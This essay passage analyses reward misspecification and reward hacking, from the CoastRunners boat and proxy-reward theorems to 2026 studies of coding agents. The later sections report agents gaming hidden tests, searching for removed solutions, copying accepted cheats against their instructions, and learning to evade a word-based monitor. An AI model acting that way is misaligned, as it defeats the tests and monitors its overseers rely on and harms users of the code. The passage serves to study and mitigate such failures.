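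Nobody can assign values to these one at a time, so the designer writes a rule that adds up points for things that happen along the way, much as a single rule about animals could fill 300 cells of Google's matrix. If the rule is within e of the true reward at every step, the same proof limits the total loss to 2Te. With an error of 0.1 per step, the limit is 40 over 200 steps. But the rule has to be nearly right in every situation the agent can reach, including those the designer never imagined.

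### The boat race

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when the company trained a reinforcement-learning agent to maximize the score.

In a boat-racing game, OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

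Suppose, for illustration, that each target is worth 10 points and a boat hits 40 of them while completing the course, scoring 400. An agent that stays in the lagoon and completes 16 circles hits 48 targets and scores 480. Someone checking the reward would see nothing wrong with 10 points per target, because a boat that hits targets is usually on course. The fault appears only when the agent hits the same targets again and again, as with Turney's repeated alarms.

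DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a problem with reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each position has a fixed value and the agent earns the change in value as it moves. A boat that earned points this way for progress along the track would lose on one side of the circle what it gained on the other. This would have prevented the circling, but someone would have had to know that the score needed it.

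Designers can also leave out an outcome because they think it is impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a person who doesn't mention that a robot should stay off the table because they don't believe it can jump that high. Asking this person to fill in a cost matrix more carefully wouldn't help, since they see no reason to list that outcome.

### Nine wrong rewards

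The boat race is a single anecdote, but Pan and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They tested nine faulty proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. They call a wrong relative weight a misweighting error, a substituted measure an ontological error, and partial monitoring a scope error.

| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
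|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaced commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
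| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaced cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network that controlled the agent. In four of the five harmful cases, agents with networks above a certain size used a different strategy, and the true reward dropped sharply.

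The clearest case involves a car joining a highway, with the average speed of all cars as the proxy reward. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it before it could merge. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 60 miles per hour and would have to slow to 55 to let it in. If it merges, all 20 cars travel at 55. If it stops, the average is 19 × 60 / 20 = 57, so the proxy improves even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

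This harm differs from that of a wrong cost matrix. When the costs are slightly wrong, a classifier can lose at most 2e by improving, whereas the larger network, with the same reward function as the smaller one, found a strategy that the smaller one had missed.

A cost matrix can express a misweighting error, because the designer has listed the right outcomes and someone who knows their true importance can correct the numbers. Changing the numbers can't fix an ontological error. A higher average speed means shorter commutes on an open road, but at the merge it can mean a longer commute for the stuck passenger, so no single weight for speed is right in both situations. Changing the numbers can't fix a scope error either, because the matrix has no cells for the unmonitored roads.

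A designer who notices that rows and columns are missing can add them, and the error then becomes an ordinary wrong number. For example, Pan and colleagues count the omission of the political cost of pandemic restrictions as ontological, but in a larger table that cost would have a weight of zero. Whether an error is a wrong number or a missing entry therefore depends on what the designer has thought to list.

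Two of the harmful cases also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because Pan and colleagues assumed that restrictions without visible infections are unpopular, but many public health officials might prefer the earlier restrictions. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether the patient wants the cheapest treatment or the safest.

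The traffic results don't have this weakness, and they show how hard it can be to notice that an agent is gaming its reward. In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when the agent exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad strategies by comparing them with the behavior of a trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

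### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an omission is certain to do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so nobody can increase all of them forever. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy.

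Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none of them can fall below zero, and that the proxy includes only revenue and engagement:

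| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. After the middle row, further optimization takes resources from things people now value more. The system keeps optimizing because it can still exchange any remaining diversity or well-being for a little more revenue.

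The last step of this argument gives the first theorem. If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

A minimum might be harmless, so the main theorem adds two conditions under which the true value must eventually fall below any given level. Roughly speaking, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This excludes perfect substitutes, such as money in two bank accounts, since a person with a fixed total could move it all into one without being worse off. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

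The second condition limits how far the theorem applies, because many things people value have a floor. In the example above, the damage stops at 14.1. The model also makes all good things compete for the same resources, but in practice one can support another, as when a factory that prevents accidents also loses fewer working days. The theorem describes what happens if optimization continues indefinitely, not when the harm begins. A designer who stops at the middle row gets the best possible result.

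Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem goes away if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But to do this, the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, which is also the difficulty in the vase example.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could do great damage between two updates for a tiny gain. In that worst case, the person should switch it off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, the person can keep choosing a proxy that covers what matters most at the moment. Each step is then an improvement until the omitted attributes matter as much as those in the proxy. The remedy also requires the robot to leave the person free to change its objective,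 which is the same ability to interfere that Wiener wrote about in 1960.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to specify in advance. They consider "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. For example, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

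Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy base their argument on a comparison between incompetence and misdirected competence. A humanoid robot that receives random commands falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between these two.

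Their theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome chosen in advance, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between safe performance and what an arbitrary objective would achieve. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied to two coin flips. The first coin lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold. The second lands heads with a probability equal to the average result of the best arbitrary objective plus half a standard deviation.

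Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.001, so D is about 4 bits. If the agent's best chance of achieving any particular outcome is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least about 4 billion bits of information about what the designer wants. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need about 4 billion comparisons.

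Dividing by p makes the number so large. Describing one safe outcome is not enough, because that outcome may be unattainable. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the designer has to list about a thousand safe ones to expect that the agent can reach one of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

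This calculation assumes that someone who knows the value of one outcome can infer nothing about the value of any other. That is unrealistic, since someone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in the next city is bad too. Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the information needed would still be enormous, because if an agent can't attain one outcome in a group, it probably can't attain similar ones.

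This reply seems too quick, because an agent that can't produce one exact record of a power grid's operation may still be able to keep the power on. If the agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a large, safe group, p is close to 1, and the bound in the example falls from 4 billion bits to about 4. The theorem is most convincing when safe outcomes don't form groups that an agent can both recognize and reach.

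Language models also start with a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people want. This could make 4 billion bits achievable, though not millions or billions of terabytes.

Marklund and colleagues state two further limits. Their theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps asking questions. Developers also usually stop training early and leave the model's parameters unchanged afterward. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximize an objective when people use it, and it's an open question whether it behaves as if it does.

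A third theorem, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' law", is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, there is a proxy with very little information that does better than no optimization, provided that the designer limits how hard the agent pursues it. The middle row of the recommendation example is a case of this. The theorem doesn't specify where to set the limit.

Mechergui and Sreedharan object to both sets of theorems because they deny that there is always one true reward for a proxy to match. Suppose a person wants a robot to press the safe one of two switches but has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to this person will make the robot press the unsafe switch. The robot should therefore try to infer what result the person expects. This objection concerns how designers should repair a reward, and it does not make an omission any less harmful.

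### Coding agents in 2026

Programmers increasingly have agents write more code than anyone can read, and judge that code by whether it passes automated tests. The test result serves as the agent's reward. This reward is a cost table with only two entries, one for passing and one for failing, but the agent can produce any program.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such tests can be. Each of its 30 programming tasks had some tests that the agent could see and others that it couldn't. For a database, the visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. The written specification required these combinations, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

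The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines. On tasks of over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

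More capable models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. The measure probably explains part of this, because Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking. An agent that tries to connect two features and fails is counted the same as one that ignores the requirement. Some cases were clearly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line program that memorized the test inputs, but a capable model has less need for shortcuts on a task it can do properly. Pan and colleagues' larger networks had no such alternative, because in the harmful cases the best strategy under the proxy was the bad one.

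Difficulty also mattered in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which tested coding models on 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects. Gui removed the official solutions from the environment and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in places where it had no legitimate reason to look. The searches usually began after an honest attempt had stalled and were rare on the easier problems.

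Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. That would explain why they kept searching when there was nothing to find, but the experiment didn't compare models with different training histories. Gui also chose tasks likely to provoke such attempts, so the results don't show how common the attempts are in everyday work.

The cost matrix treats each decision separately, but one agent's hack can influence another agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. Their instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

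Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Seeing a teammate's successful cheat had an even larger effect. One experiment varied how many accepted cheats appeared in the team's shared record:

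| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of the models may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5.

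An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents may have taken the record partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass. Taking it as permission fits a weakness in treating a reward as evidence of what people want. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their reasoning, even though their instructions explicitly forbade what the system had accepted.

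Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share who cheated after three further rounds from 30% to 12%. The habit doesn't always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a different experiment, however, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

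Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and about 80% of the agents used the same model. A less controlled case suggests that cheating can spread without being planted. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the problems still open. Other agents audited the fakes and complained about them without being asked.

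### Penalizing each hack

When someone discovers a missing cost, adding it can work for agents too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers subtracted a fixed penalty whenever they detected a hack during training. Raising the penalty reduced one model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. The method requires a way to identify hacks during training.

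The size of the penalty matters too. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a setup in which a program earns 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing. A monitor rates how likely the program is to be a cheat, from 0 to 1, and training subtracts this rating multiplied by a weight. The results for four cases are:

| | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success, rated 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
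| Honest success, wrongly rated 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Cheat, rated 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |
| Honest failure, rated 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty weight of 0.5, a cheat that the monitor catches with certainty still scores more than an honest failure, while at a weight of 10, an honest solution that looks slightly suspicious scores less than no solution. The weight trades misses against false alarms, and the designer can set it as Elkan would, by comparing the costs of the two errors.

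The agent changes during training in response to the penalty, unlike the accounts a fraud detector examines. The researchers tried a simple monitor, with a weight of 10, that scored programs by the words in them. It detected cheats very well at first, but by step 240 it rated most of them as honest, and 46% of the programs that passed the tests were cheats. The model had learned to evade this monitor without learning to stop cheating. A second monitor, which the researchers had not used in training, still detected 96% of the cheats.

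Whether the penalty prevents hacking can depend on how a developer applies it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares several ways of using monitors during training. Lowering the reward when a monitor detected a hack kept hacking near zero in all three training runs. Adding the penalty directly to the training loss worked at first, but most versions failed as training continued. By step 720, all the monitors used this way failed to flag known examples of hacking.

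A developer can also keep adding penalties as new hacks appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this in clinical counseling and creative writing, where a learned reward model scored the answers. The growing list of penalties allowed longer training and produced better answers than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the newly discovered hacks didn't prevent hacking, and its accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

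If ten strategies score higher than honest work, penalizing the best one makes the second-best the new optimum. The developer has to find all ten, or stop training before the agent finds one they missed. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but they think there are too many possible failures to identify beforehand.

Penalizing an agent after its first hack is good enough for a boat going in circles, since the developers can change the score and retrain it. It is much less useful if the first hack does serious damage. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a power grid and reduces recorded outages by weakening the protective shutdowns, which could lead to a major blackout. Agents have already caused harm outside a test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*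 (2026), about 700 agents looking for ways to beat a test joined an attack on another company.
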